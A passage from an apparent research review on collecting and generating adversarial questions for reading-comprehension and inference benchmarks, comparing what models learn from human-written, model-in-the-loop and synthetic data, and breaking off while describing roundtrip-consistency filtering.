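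The organisers tested each question on several leading models before any person reviewed it. A question with an exact answer passed only if the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if they did no better than chance. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the contributors improve their questions, and a second round of review selected the best. The exam had 3,000 questions when Scale AI announced the first results, and 2,500 after public review.

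The prize money comes to about $7 per attempt, $38 per question that the models failed and $200 per question in the final exam. The full cost was higher, because these figures leave out the reviewers, the organisers, the computing and most of the contributors' time. There was no base pay, so *b* in the formula is zero and contributors earned nothing for failed attempts. At least 1,950 of the final 2,500 questions won no money, which suggests that co-authorship was a large part of the reward.

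About 19% of attempts defeated the models, close to crowdworkers' 17.6% against RoBERTa. The two rates measure different things because contributors to the exam could revise a question and try again. Still, the higher price seems to come more from the contributors' expertise and the strict review than from a lower success rate.

Expensive questions like the exam's may also not stay difficult for long. The models that Phan and colleagues tested before its release scored between 2.7% and 13.4%, but the researchers already thought it plausible that models would score above 50% by the end of 2025.

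Most people couldn't answer these questions either, but the prompts in *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, are closer to AdversarialQA in that respect. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. In May and June 2026, the researchers tried each candidate question four times on each of five models. They kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong and the question was simple, relatable and surprising for a leading model to fail. They built the exam from the 321 questions that remained.

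One error in 20 is a much lower bar than the Last Exam's. If each model had an independent 4% chance of error on every try, a question would still pass this part of the screening 56% of the time:

$$1 - 0.96^{20} \approx 0.56$$

The exam is meant to measure how consistently models answer easy questions, so its low bar isn't direct evidence that harder failures were impossible to find. But even on the finished exam, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Google DeepMind is now offering $50,000 in prizes for more tasks that leading models fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The three-week contest was announced on 24 November 2026, and the price per accepted task is not yet known.

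## What models learn from human adversarial data

Adversarial questions are only worth their extra cost if they teach a model something that ordinary questions don't. Synthetic adversarial data would have to provide the same benefit. To measure how large that benefit is and where it appears, researchers have trained copies of the same model on similar amounts of adversarial and standard data, with results that look contradictory. Adversarial data nearly doubled RoBERTa's score on hard questions in "Beat the AI", but it lowered scores on most outside datasets in Kaushik and colleagues' randomised study. In the 20-round study by Wallace and colleagues, it was worse than standard data at first and better later.

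### Learning from questions that fooled another model

Bartolo and colleagues trained new copies of BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa on one part of AdversarialQA at a time and tested them on all three parts. For comparison, they also trained copies on an equal number of SQuAD questions about the same passages, so neither the amount of data nor the choice of passages could explain a difference. They repeated each run with ten random seeds. These are RoBERTa's average F1 scores:

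| Training data (10,000 questions) | SQuAD test | BiDAF part | BERT part | RoBERTa part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| BiDAF part | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| BERT part | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| RoBERTa part | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

Training on any of the three adversarial parts raised RoBERTa's F1 on the RoBERTa part from 22.1 to about 40. It made little difference which model the writers had been trying to fool. Questions written against BiDAF, a much weaker model, raised the score to 39.9, and questions written against RoBERTa itself raised it to 41.0, a gap within the variation between seeds. BERT showed the same pattern. Adversarial data can therefore stay useful for training after better models have surpassed the one it was written to fool. Attacks on an old model, which are cheaper to collect, may also teach a newer model almost as much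 as attacks on the newer model would.

Some of RoBERTa's improvement comes from how the test was built. The RoBERTa part contains only questions that one SQuAD-trained RoBERTa got wrong, which puts other SQuAD-trained RoBERTas at a disadvantage. Retraining RoBERTa on SQuAD with new seeds raises its score to at most 26.7 F1, well short of 41. BERT is a cleaner check because these questions weren't selected for BERT's errors. BERT's score on the RoBERTa part rose from 23.0 after training on SQuAD to 41.2 after training on the RoBERTa part.

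BiDAF did not benefit as BERT and RoBERTa did. After training on the questions it had answered incorrectly, it scored 11.6 F1 on the BiDAF part, down from 15.7 after training on SQuAD. Its score on SQuAD fell from 54.3 to 20.9. BERT and RoBERTa learned patterns from the hard questions that they could apply to new ones, but BiDAF apparently could not.

RoBERTa's SQuAD score also fell, from 82.8 to 72.1, as the model in the loop got stronger. Bartolo and colleagues' main explanation is that questions written against stronger models are less like SQuAD questions. They also suggest that RoBERTa may have trouble learning from questions designed to defeat it, in which case a stronger model might learn more from them.

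The drop disappeared when the researchers added the adversarial questions to SQuAD's full training set of 87,599 questions instead of training on them alone. Trained only on SQuAD, RoBERTa scored 86.3 on the SQuAD test and 26.7 on the RoBERTa part. Adding the RoBERTa part to the training data raised these scores to 86.5 and 45.9. The RoBERTa part was the most useful of the three to add, although training on it alone had given worse results on most tests than training on the BiDAF part alone. Bartolo and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on the RoBERTa part overfits to its questions, and that a large number of ordinary questions prevents this.

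Training on SQuAD and all three parts gave RoBERTa 86.9 F1 on SQuAD, 74.1 on the BiDAF part, 65.1 on the BERT part and 52.7 on the RoBERTa part. Synthetic data would have to reach these scores if it replaced the human questions, and exceed them if it were added to those questions. A single non-expert scored 73.7 on the RoBERTa part, so there is still room for improvement there.

Bartolo and colleagues also tested RoBERTa on two datasets from outside the project, and the large gain from adversarial training was on the one that was also adversarial. On DROP, which was collected with a BiDAF model in the loop, RoBERTa scored 39.4 after training on SQuAD and 51.2 to 55.4 after training on one of the adversarial parts. On NaturalQuestions, which was collected without a model in the loop, it scored 62.8 after SQuAD, 66.9 after the BiDAF part and 61.6 after the RoBERTa part.

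### A randomised comparison

Different workers wrote the questions in SQuAD and AdversarialQA, years apart. Kaushik and colleagues removed these differences by randomly assigning workers to write with or without a model in the loop, on the same passages and for the same base pay. The passages were the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles. The BERT and ELECTRA models in the loop had been trained on 23,100 questions from a version of NaturalQuestions.

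Each worker wrote five questions about a passage. For every passage where at least one question fooled BERT, the researchers counted the successes and built three training sets:

- the questions that fooled BERT
- the same number of questions drawn at random from all the attempts to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded
- the same number drawn at random from the questions written without a model.

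If two of the five questions on a passage had fooled BERT, each set got two questions on that passage. Each set had about 11,300 questions in total. The researchers trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set and tested them on AdversarialQA and on 12 datasets from a 2019 shared task on reading comprehension, including news stories, trivia and biomedical text.

The table gives RoBERTa's F1 on AdversarialQA and a selection of the outside datasets. The last row averages the published scores over all 12.

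| Test data | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random attempts to fool BERT | Trained on standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, BiDAF part | 61.9 | 63.4 | 55.0 |
| AdversarialQA, BERT part | 42.5 | 43.6 | 32.1 |
| AdversarialQA, RoBERTa part | 32.2 | 31.6 | 23.4 |
| DROP | 46.8 | 51.2 | 38.9 |
| NaturalQuestions | 56.6 | 62.6 | 61.7 |
| SQuAD | 77.6 | 81.4 | 82.2 |
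| NewsQA | 50.7 | 56.1 | 61.9 |
| SearchQA | 21.5 | 23.6 | 33.0 |
| Average of the 12 outside datasets | 51.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |

Both kinds of adversarial data helped RoBERTa on AdversarialQA, whose questions other people had written to fool other models. In 11 of 12 cases on the outside datasets, standard questions were better training data than questions that had fooled BERT. The exception was again DROP.

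The benefit on AdversarialQA also depended on which model was trained. BERT gained much less than RoBERTa, and ELECTRA did no better after training on questions written to fool it than after training on standard questions.

### Trying to fool the model and succeeding

RoBERTa did better on all 12 outside datasets when trained on the random attempts than on the successful ones, and about equally well on AdversarialQA. About 70% of the gap in average scores between training on standard questions and training on successful attempts comes from keeping only the successes, and the rest comes from asking people to fool the model. The sets built around ELECTRA gave the same order with smaller gaps. RoBERTa averaged 56.4 F1 after training on successful attempts, 58.2 after random attempts and 59.5 after standard questions.

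One possible reason is that the successes cover a narrower range of questions. Among 1,130 held-out questions of each kind, 148 of the standard questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the random attempts and 50 of the successes. For "who", the counts were 220, 182 and 159. BERT was probably good at finding dates and people, so writers learned to avoid asking for them. Keeping only the successes then removed many of the date and person questions they still wrote. A model trained on the successes therefore gets less practice on questions that are common elsewhere.

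Another possible reason is bad data. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and invalid questions can pass as successes, so the successes probably contained more mistakes than the random attempts did. The published comparison can't separate the effect of these mistakes from the effect of the narrower range of questions.

Results from Adversarial NLI seem to point the other way. Nie and colleagues compared statements that had fooled the model, and whose labels people had verified, with an equal number of unverified statements, most of which the model had classified correctly. The verified statements were much better training data, especially in later rounds. However, some of their advantage may have come from the label checking, and the test examples were also verified statements that had fooled a model. Statements that fool a model may be the best training data for a test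 made of similar statements, provided that someone has removed the mislabeled ones.

A program that generates many synthetic questions and keeps only those a model gets wrong would use the selection rule that did worst on Kaushik and colleagues' outside datasets. Their results suggest also keeping some of the questions the model gets right.

Their results also show the limits of mixing in ordinary data. They added each set to the original 23,100 NaturalQuestions examples and trained RoBERTa again:

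| Training data | Original validation set | AdversarialQA, RoBERTa part | Average of the 12 outside datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions only | 80.5 | 25.0 | 59.1 |
| Plus questions that fooled BERT | 80.0 | 36.4 | 55.8 |
| Plus random attempts to fool BERT | 80.3 | 35.2 | 60.3 |
| Plus standard questions | 80.4 | 27.6 | 61.4 |

As in "Beat the AI", mixing in a kind of data preserved the model's score on that kind. But RoBERTa still got worse on the outside datasets when the researchers added only successful attacks. Adding random attempts instead improved the AdversarialQA score by nearly as much and left the outside average about one point below what standard questions achieved. For a developer who cares about both kinds of test, adding random attempts looks like the best of the three options.

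### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace and colleagues suspected that one round of adversarial collection was too few. Running 20 rounds on a broad task would have taken years, so they used a small one. They took ten paragraphs from old books in Project Gutenberg, an online library. The paragraphs covered topics such as how sound works, yellow fever experiments and the life of Michael Faraday. Workers wrote statements about these paragraphs, and the model had to decide whether each statement definitely followed from its paragraph.

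Each round added 550 statements for each of three methods: writing with no model, writing against a fixed RoBERTa, and writing against a RoBERTa retrained after every round (the dynamic loop). All three started from the same model, already trained for the task on existing inference datasets. Each worker wrote ten statements about one paragraph, which gave them time to learn how the model behaved.

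For the non-adversarial test set, eight researchers wrote 1,000 varied statements about the same ten paragraphs without using a model. The team removed 21 statements that crowdworkers found unclear. Individual crowdworkers were right 93.2% of the time on the remaining 979.

The model trained on standard data led for only the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the dynamic loop reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on standard data, which implies about 79% accuracy for standard data. The model trained on attacks against the fixed RoBERTa scored between the two, and all the differences were statistically significant. Wallace and colleagues think that a small set of varied, difficult examples is hard to learn from, but that the variety helps once there are enough examples.

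They also trained ALBERT, a different transformer, on each dataset to check whether the data helped only the model that people had been attacking. ALBERT started at 69.1% and reached 83.1% with standard data, 84.6% with attacks on the fixed model and 85.8% with data from the dynamic loop. The order was the same as for RoBERTa, but the advantage of dynamic over standard data was about half as large. Attacks on the fixed model were enough to produce more than half of that advantage, so retraining accounts for only part of it.

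To explain the results, the researchers compared the three datasets after cutting them to the same number of examples:

| Measure | No model | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words used | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different two-word sequences | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity of each statement to its nearest match | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
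| Reading level | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy of a model that sees only the statement | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Share of high-overlap statements that follow from the paragraph | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

The first three rows measure diversity. Data from the dynamic loop was the most diverse on all three, but the differences are modest. Its statements were also about 20% longer than the standard ones, and longer statements naturally contain more distinct words and word pairs.

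The evidence on artefacts, meaning cues that give away the label, is stronger. If a model never sees the paragraph, any accuracy well above the share of the more common label must come from how people phrased the statements. Both adversarial datasets contained fewer such cues. The last row covers statements that share over 90% of their words with the paragraph. Among standard statements, 41.5% followed from the paragraph overall, and high overlap raised that share by about 13 points, compared with only about 2 points in the data from the dynamic loop.

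The model's improvement did not carry over to other test sets. Wallace and colleagues tested the three final models on MNLI, a standard inference dataset with many kinds of text, and HANS, which is designed to detect reliance on cues such as word overlap. All three scored about the same as each other and as the model they had started from. The dynamic loop had produced data with less of the overlap cue, but training on it did not make the model noticeably less dependent on the cue elsewhere. The clear gain was on new statements about the ten paragraphs used in training, each with about 700 examples.

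### Why the results differ

The similarity between training and test data probably explains more of the disagreement than any other factor. This explanation also fits an earlier experiment on a different task. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained a BERT model to detect offensive messages. They collected 3,000 offensive messages from people who saw no model, and another 3,000 over three rounds from people trying to get such messages past the detector, which they retrained after each round. F1 here measures how well the detector finds offensive messages, not the overlap between two answers.

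After three rounds, the detector trained on adversarial messages scored 67.6 F1 on the adversarial test, compared with 41.8 for the one trained on standard messages. It did worse on the standard test, at 83.7 against 88.0, and on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, at 78.0 against 82.1. Differences in the messages may explain these results. About 18% of the standard messages contained profanity, but only 1% to 3% of the adversarial ones did, because the detector caught swearing easily and people relied more on negation and figurative language instead. Training on their messages taught the detector to handle subtler insults but gave it fewer obvious ones to learn from.

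Adversarial data sometimes helps on an outside test, mainly when that test requires skills the writers happened to target. Nie and colleagues ran RoBERTa on a set of tests for specific weaknesses, before and after adding Adversarial NLI to its training data. Its accuracy on numerical reasoning rose from 62.1% to 80.6%, which makes sense because writers in the first two rounds had often used numbers. On one set of antonym questions, its accuracy rose from 81.6% to 85.9%. Scores for negation and word overlap changed by less than a point. The same reason may explain why DROP, which has many questions about numbers and comparisons, was the exception in Kaushik and colleagues' study. In a sample of 100 questions, 18 of the random attempts to fool BERT required numerical reasoning, compared with 7 of the standard questions.

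A gain on an adversarial test can have more than one cause. With Adversarial NLI in its training data, RoBERTa got 48.9% of the second-round test right, up from 25.4% with only standard data. But a version given the statement without the passage got 46.3%, up from 29.4%. Nie and colleagues conclude that the test is so hard that current models can barely improve on guessing from the statement. Much of the gain could also have come from learning how the writers phrased the statements.

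Whether adversarial examples are mixed with standard data explains why some studies found a loss on ordinary data and others did not. Nie and colleagues replaced part of a standard training set with the same number of adversarial examples. Accuracy on the first adversarial round's development set rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, while accuracy on SNLI, one of the standard datasets, barely changed (92.5% to 92.3%). When they trained only on adversarial examples, SNLI accuracy was 83.5%. *Effects of Human Adversarial and Affable Samples on BERT Generalization* (2023) reaches a related conclusion, but it defines adversarial examples as ones that are similar to each other but have different labels. Moderate numbers of these, combined with more varied examples, substantially improved BERT's robustness.

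It is less clear whether adversarial data helps large language models more than it harms them. A current language model learns from far more varied data than BERT or RoBERTa did, so adding 10,000 adversarial questions would probably do less damage to its other abilities. The model might also learn less from these questions if it can already answer most of them.

The effects of data size and the number of rounds are hard to separate because each new round in Wallace and colleagues' study also added data. Standard data did better when the datasets were small, so researchers running a short project might wrongly conclude that adversarial collection doesn't work. But size alone doesn't explain why adversarial data did worse in Kaushik and colleagues' study. Their training sets were larger than Wallace and colleagues' final sets, though spread over thousands of passages instead of ten. More rounds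 might have helped, but Wallace and colleagues' results on MNLI and HANS don't indicate that 20 rounds improve performance on unfamiliar text.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that more rounds always help. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses an idealised loop in which, each round, annotators find all of the current model's errors, the organisers mix these with the earlier data, and developers train a new model on the mixture. Suppose first that training is perfect, so each model gets everything in its training mixture right and no model repeats an earlier model's error. A majority vote of three successive models is then always right, because it could be wrong only if at least two of them made the same error.

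Real training leaves some errors. If each model can still be wrong on a share *ε* of its training mixture, and the initial data is similar enough to the data that matters, the error of the three-model vote is at most on the order of *ε*²:

$$\text{error}\big(\text{majority}(h_0, h_1, h_2)\big) \le O(\epsilon^2)$$

Here *h*<sub>0</sub>, *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> are the models from the first three rounds. With *ε* at 10%, *ε*² is 1%, although the bound also includes an unspecified constant. Shirali and colleagues prove that in some cases, no number of further rounds reduces the error below the order of *ε*². As more errors enter the mixture, the examples from any one earlier round make up a smaller share of it, so a new model can fail on some of those examples again while keeping its overall error below *ε*.

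This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't conflict with the gains that Wallace and colleagues saw after their fourth round. Their rounds were also much smaller than the theoretical ones, since 550 statements can't cover all of a model's errors. But the theory does imply that wrong labels can build up in any long-running loop. A good model's predictions will keep differing from a wrong label, so the example keeps counting as an error and the loop keeps selecting it. The same can happen in a synthetic pipeline that selects questions a model gets wrong, so the pipeline needs another way to find wrong labels if no person checks them.

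## Generating adversarial questions from passages

*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* describes a pipeline that generates adversarial questions, with separate components for steps that a human writer does more or less at once. The pipeline takes passages from Wikipedia, marks the spans that could be answers, and writes one question for each span. A final stage filters the questions or corrects their answers. To compare designs for a component, the researchers generated questions with each design, trained a RoBERTa model only on those questions, and scored it on SQuAD and AdversarialQA.

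### Choosing the passages

The pipeline starts from the 18,891 passages in SQuAD's training set. The researchers later added other Wikipedia passages and checked them for overlap with the test data. They reduced every text to lower-case words and numbers, then looked for any run of eight words that a new passage shared with the test data. They removed the 0.3% of new passages that contained one. This check catches copied text, but it would miss a paragraph that gives the same facts in different words.

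A generator trained on all of SQuAD might also memorise its questions and reproduce them, so the researchers trained the answer selector and the question generator on questions about only 2,596 of the passages. About 86% of the SQuAD passages were therefore new to both components when the pipeline ran.

At this stage, the pipeline does not check whether a passage suits hard questions before generating them. The linguists who attacked a model on Dynabench, by contrast, skipped passages that looked unlikely to yield any.

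### Finding the answers people would ask about

The answer selector takes a passage and returns a list of spans as candidate answers. The researchers could compare this list with the answers people had asked about in the combined SQuAD and AdversarialQA data, an average of 13 per passage. Named entities (people, places, organisations and dates) and noun phrases are the obvious candidates because standard software can already find them.

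Across all the test passages, the named-entity tagger found 30.0% of the answers that people chose, and the noun-phrase method found 36.9%. In a paragraph about Super Bowl 50, for example, people chose 22 answers, including names such as "Denver Broncos", the score "24–10", the word "gold" and the whole clause about the Broncos defeating the Panthers. The tagger returned none of the last three.

Human answers also overlap. In the same paragraph, people chose "Levi's Stadium", "Santa Clara" and a longer span that contains both. In the test data, a third of the answers overlap another, and 94.1% of passages have at least one overlap. A tagger that labels each word as inside or outside an answer can't return both a short span and a longer one around it.

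The researchers' own method, Self-Attention Labelling (SAL), gives every possible span its own probability:

$$p(a_{ij} \mid c) = \sigma(z_{ij}), \qquad z_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{k=1}^{d} s_{ik}\, e_{kj}$$

Here *c* is the passage, *a<sub>ij</sub>* is the span that starts at token *i* and ends at token *j*, and *z<sub>ij</sub>* is the score of that span. For each token, a RoBERTa model produces two lists of *d* numbers. The numbers *s<sub>ik</sub>* describe token *i* as a possible start, and the numbers *e<sub>kj</sub>* describe token *j* as a possible end. Multiplying token *i*'s start list by token *j*'s end list, entry by entry, and adding the products gives a total that should be high if the start and end belong together. Dividing this total by √*d* keeps the scores from growing with the length of the lists. The sigmoid function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>), turns the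 score into a probability. SAL selects spans using a probability threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to a score of 0.

The researchers adapted this formula from attention, the mechanism that transformers use to relate tokens to each other. In ordinary attention, the weights a token assigns must add up to 1, so a high weight for one token leaves less for the rest. SAL's probabilities have no such constraint, so a short span and a longer one containing it can both get 0.9.

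SAL learns from the human answers. It rules out spans that end before they start, lie outside the passage or exceed a maximum length. Only about 13 of the thousands of possible spans in a passage are correct. A model that rejected every span would therefore be right almost every time, so the researchers gave the correct spans extra weight in training.

In the table, precision and recall count whole spans instead of tokens, with the human answers as the reference. The last two columns give RoBERTa's F1 after training on 87,000 questions generated from each method's spans.

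| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | RoBERTa on SQuAD | RoBERTa on the RoBERTa part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 30.3 | 30.0 | 27.1 | 69.9 | 24.1 |
| Noun phrases | 17.4 | 36.9 | 22.5 | 62.7 | 25.1 |
| Entities, noun phrases, adjectives, numbers and clauses | 12.7 | 65.2 | 20.7 | 72.7 | 27.0 |
| RoBERTa, 15 most likely spans | 22.5 | 26.6 | 23.7 | 79.7 | 27.1 |
| BART, writing out 15 answers | 27.7 | 31.3 | 28.6 | – | – |
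| SAL | 28.6 | 44.2 | 33.7 | 82.0 | 33.5 |

SAL found far more of the human answers than the named-entity tagger did, with only slightly lower precision. The broadest tagger found 65.2% of the human answers, but about seven in eight of the spans it proposed matched none of them.

Precision somewhat understates the quality of every method's answers, because people didn't ask about everything they could have. For example, SAL proposed "San Francisco Bay Area" in the Super Bowl paragraph, which counts as a mistake even though it would make a good answer. SAL does better only on average. In that paragraph, it matched 7 of the 22 human answers, while the named-entity tagger matched 8.

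Agreement with the human list poorly predicted how useful the questions were for training. RoBERTa's 15 most likely spans matched human answers less well than named entities did, yet training on the resulting questions gave a SQuAD score almost 10 points higher. One possible reason is that a model trained only on named-entity answers gets no practice at returning clauses or descriptions.

### Writing a question for a chosen answer

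The question generator is a BART model that receives the passage and one chosen answer. The researchers fine-tuned it on different sets of human questions to see what it learned from each. The sets were 10,000 SQuAD questions, each of the three parts of AdversarialQA, all three parts together, and all three parts combined with the SQuAD questions.

One example is a passage about the Master, a character in the television series *Doctor Who*. Derek Jacobi reintroduced the character in the 2007 episode "Utopia", and John Simm then took over the role. The chosen answer is "Derek Jacobi".

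| BART trained on | Question it wrote | Valid questions, out of 30 | RoBERTa on SQuAD (F1) | RoBERTa on the RoBERTa part (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Who portrayed the Master in the 2007 episode "Utopia"? | 27 | 82.6 | 22.3 |
| BiDAF part | Who replaced John Simm as the Tenth Doctor? | 21 | 80.4 | 32.5 |
| BERT part | Who played the Master in the 2007 episode "Utopia"? | 23 | 80.2 | 29.5 |
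| RoBERTa part | Who was the first actor to play the Master? | 21 | 77.9 | 32.0 |
| All three parts | Who played the Master first, Derek Jacobi or John Simm? | 23 | 80.1 | 33.3 |
| SQuAD and all three parts | Who re-introduced the character of the Master? | 28 | 84.7 | 28.8 |

After training on SQuAD, BART generated a question that follows the passage closely. After training on the RoBERTa part or on all of AdversarialQA, it generated questions about the order of events, which require a reader to compare the two actors. The question about the first actor is not quite fair, because the passage describes a "re-introduction", so somebody must have played the Master before Jacobi. The question generated after training on the BiDAF part is wrong, because Simm played the Master and not the Doctor.

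The researchers checked 30 questions from each version by hand. A question counted as valid if it had only one clearly best answer, and that answer was a single continuous span, could be found by a person given enough time, and was the one BART had received. With the combined training data, 28 questions (93.3%) were valid, compared with 21 (70%) for the RoBERTa part alone. That difference is probably real, but the samples are too small for a difference of one question to be meaningful.

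A generator can produce more invalid questions and still provide better training data for a hard test. The version trained on the RoBERTa part generated fewer valid questions than the one trained on SQuAD, but its questions raised RoBERTa's score on the RoBERTa part from 22.3 to 32.0. Every version in this comparison generated about 87,600 questions for answers that people had chosen, so neither the amount of data nor the answer selector can explain the gain.

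The combined data gave the highest F1 on SQuAD and on the BiDAF and BERT parts, but on the RoBERTa part it was 4.5 points worse than AdversarialQA alone. The researchers nonetheless describe it as consistently the best source. Adding ordinary questions seems to have made BART's output more reliable but less difficult.

### Why harder questions lose their answer

All 180 questions in the manual check were grammatical, but 37 failed. In 32 of these, BART had generated a well-formed question whose correct answer was not the one it was given.

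Questions that called for outside knowledge, such as "Which is not a country?", usually still fitted their intended answers, but those that required working something out from the passage, such as "What is the first place mentioned?", often did not.

BART's training probably explains this. BART can write an easy question by rearranging the sentence that contains the chosen answer, which makes the answer correct almost automatically. But a question about the first place mentioned fits the chosen answer only if no other place comes earlier in the passage. BART would have to solve the question to write it correctly, and its training doesn't directly reward that. It learns to predict the words of human questions one at a time, and "What is the first place mentioned?" resembles a human adversarial question whatever the chosen answer is.

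Larger models make similar mistakes. In *Reverse Question Answering*, Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024) gave 16 language models an answer without a passage and asked for a matching question. Given the answer 488, GPT-4 wrote a question about the sum of the first eight prime numbers, then correctly answered it with 77. In 33% of cases, Claude Opus also wrote an invalid question and then answered it correctly.

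Among questions whose answers were plain numbers, the invalid ones often combined several steps, while the valid ones usually needed only one step or a single fact. For answers such as names and titles, most models were slightly better at writing questions than at answering them. Models therefore seem to struggle with planning several steps towards a fixed answer, rather than with writing questions in general. A model can often answer a question that it got wrong while writing, so the pipeline's filtering stage uses a second pass to catch many of these errors.

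### Decoding and end-to-end generation

BART can choose its words in several ways, including beam search, which keeps a few of the most probable partial questions at each step, and nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the most probable ones and tends to give more variety. The researchers tried 13 settings and found little difference. RoBERTa's F1 after training on the questions ranged from 80.7 to 83.2 on SQuAD and from 26.8 to 31.9 on the RoBERTa part. A nucleus sampling setting did best overall, but they chose beam search because it was about twice as efficient. Generating several questions for each answer gave them more data but worse results.

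In another experiment, BART chose the answer and wrote the question together, without a separate answer selector. RoBERTa trained on this output scored 77.9 F1 on SQuAD and 28.3 on the RoBERTa part. With SAL choosing the answers, the scores were 82.6 and 32.8 before any filtering. Without the selector, BART tended to produce examples with similar answers.

### Imitation without feedback

BART's questions are adversarial only in style. It learned from the wording of the questions in AdversarialQA, which were included because BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa answered them incorrectly, but it receives no feedback in this process on whether its own questions fool a model.

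Many of the pipeline's questions are easy for a trained model. Six RoBERTa models answered the roughly 567,000 questions it generated from SAL's answers, and all six returned the intended answer for 250,188 of them, or about 44%.

This does not necessarily hurt training. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, RoBERTa did better on outside datasets when its training data included failed attacks as well as successful ones.

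Imitation limits the questions the generator can produce, because BART can only recombine patterns that worked against three older models. If the model being trained already handles those patterns, more questions of the same kind will improve it little. Later methods address this by rewarding the generator for questions that are difficult for the current model.

### Prompting current models for hard questions

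Language models can now write questions from instructions alone, so a developer no longer has to fine-tune a generator on human adversarial data. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) tested this in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* by giving GPT-4-Turbo Wikipedia passages and asking for questions like those in the human-written datasets DROP and CondaQA. CondaQA tests reasoning about negation.

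The instructions written for the original crowdworkers worked badly as prompts, so the researchers wrote new ones. In their first attempts, 25% of the DROP questions and 37.5% of the CondaQA questions were valid. They then had the model write eight questions per passage, used further calls to the model to check each requirement, and kept the first question that passed. After several rounds of revision, 88.7% of the DROP questions and 72.8% of the CondaQA questions were valid. Some improvements did not transfer between the datasets. For example, listing nine kinds of reasoning in the prompt helped with DROP, but a similar list sharply reduced validity for CondaQA.

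The valid generated questions were also easier than the human-written ones. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 90.9 F1 on the generated DROP questions and 74.3 on the human-written ones, and four other models scored 18 to 24 points higher on the generated questions. On CondaQA, all five models scored higher on the generated questions, though one did so by only 0.4 points.

Part of the DROP gap may arise because the people who wrote the original dataset needed questions that BiDAF would get wrong, while GPT-4-Turbo had no such requirement. Gill and colleagues also suspect that breaking the task into small, checkable steps made the questions more valid but less difficult. GPT-4-Turbo is now an old model, and a current one might write harder questions from the same prompts.

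Developers can also have a model make a question harder over several rounds. *CoDiQ* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with mathematics and coding problems for up to eight rounds. The prompt lists six ways to add difficulty, such as disguising a known theorem or reversing the problem. Another model checks whether each new version is solvable, and the process stops if it isn't or if the question has become easier.

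When the models reasoned longer, their questions became harder, but fewer were solvable. On a relative difficulty scale from 0 to 100, the detailed prompt raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 36.3 to 53.4 when every question counted, but lowered it from 49.4 to 45.8 when only questions that passed the solvability check counted. The larger GLM-4.6 kept most of its questions solvable, and its score under the stricter rule rose from 68.5 to 78.3. These scores come from automatic judges, so they are weaker evidence of difficulty than actual wrong answers.

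The solvability check makes mistakes. Experts found that 82% of the accepted questions in the finished dataset were sound, but about 10% of the rejected questions were sound too. Peng and colleagues found that the checking model had misclassified these as unsolvable because they were too hard for it, so a pipeline like this can discard some of its best questions.

Another approach is to write the question and answer first, then documents that make the answer hard to find. Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025), in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, had GPT-4o write a question, such as how a tenant can refuse a rent increase, and an answer with several points. GPT-4o then wrote similar questions whose answers don't apply to the original question, such as how to raise the rent on a flat one is subletting. Finally, it wrote long documents that scatter the relevant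 and irrelevant points among other material. A smaller model checked that the documents contained every point of the answer and that the irrelevant points were in fact irrelevant.

GPT-4o answered 55.3% of these questions correctly, compared with 78% of the questions it wrote when prompted directly. For both sets, Patel and colleagues discarded the same proportion of questions that a smaller model could answer, so this filtering is unlikely to explain the gap. BART and GPT-4o both worked from a known answer, but BART had a fixed passage and could make a question difficult only through its wording. GPT-4o could write documents that made a plainly worded question hard.

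Work on search agents, which are language models that look up information over many steps, makes questions harder by requiring information from several linked sources. *OpenSeeker* (2026) describes a pipeline that starts from a network of linked web pages and generates questions that require following several links. It also replaces names with vague descriptions to keep an agent from skipping most of the steps by searching for a name. A final check removes questions that are too easy or can't be solved.

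Requiring several links gives developers more control over how a question is built than asking a model to make it harder. But a question with many steps isn't always hard to answer. *GRADS* (2026) warns that added evidence can make a question look larger without being needed to answer it. A model can then skip the extra steps, much as earlier models answered SQuAD questions by matching words.

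## Filtering and relabelling synthetic questions

When a model gets a generated question wrong, either the question is hard or its labelled answer is wrong. In both cases the predicted span doesn't match the label, so a program can't tell them apart from the mismatch alone. Most of the invalid questions BART generated were well formed, but their correct answer differed from the one BART had been given. Training on these questions would train a model to give wrong answers. But a pipeline that removes every question a trained model misses also removes the hard questions it was built to produce.

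### Roundtrip consistency

The usual filter comes from Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*. One of their passages says that Boston took part in the first modern World Series in 1903. Their method has four steps:

1. One model picks a possible answer from the passage, "1903".
2. A second model writes a question for it, "when did the red sox first go to the world series".
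3. A third model reads the passage and the question, without the chosen answer, and returns its own answer.
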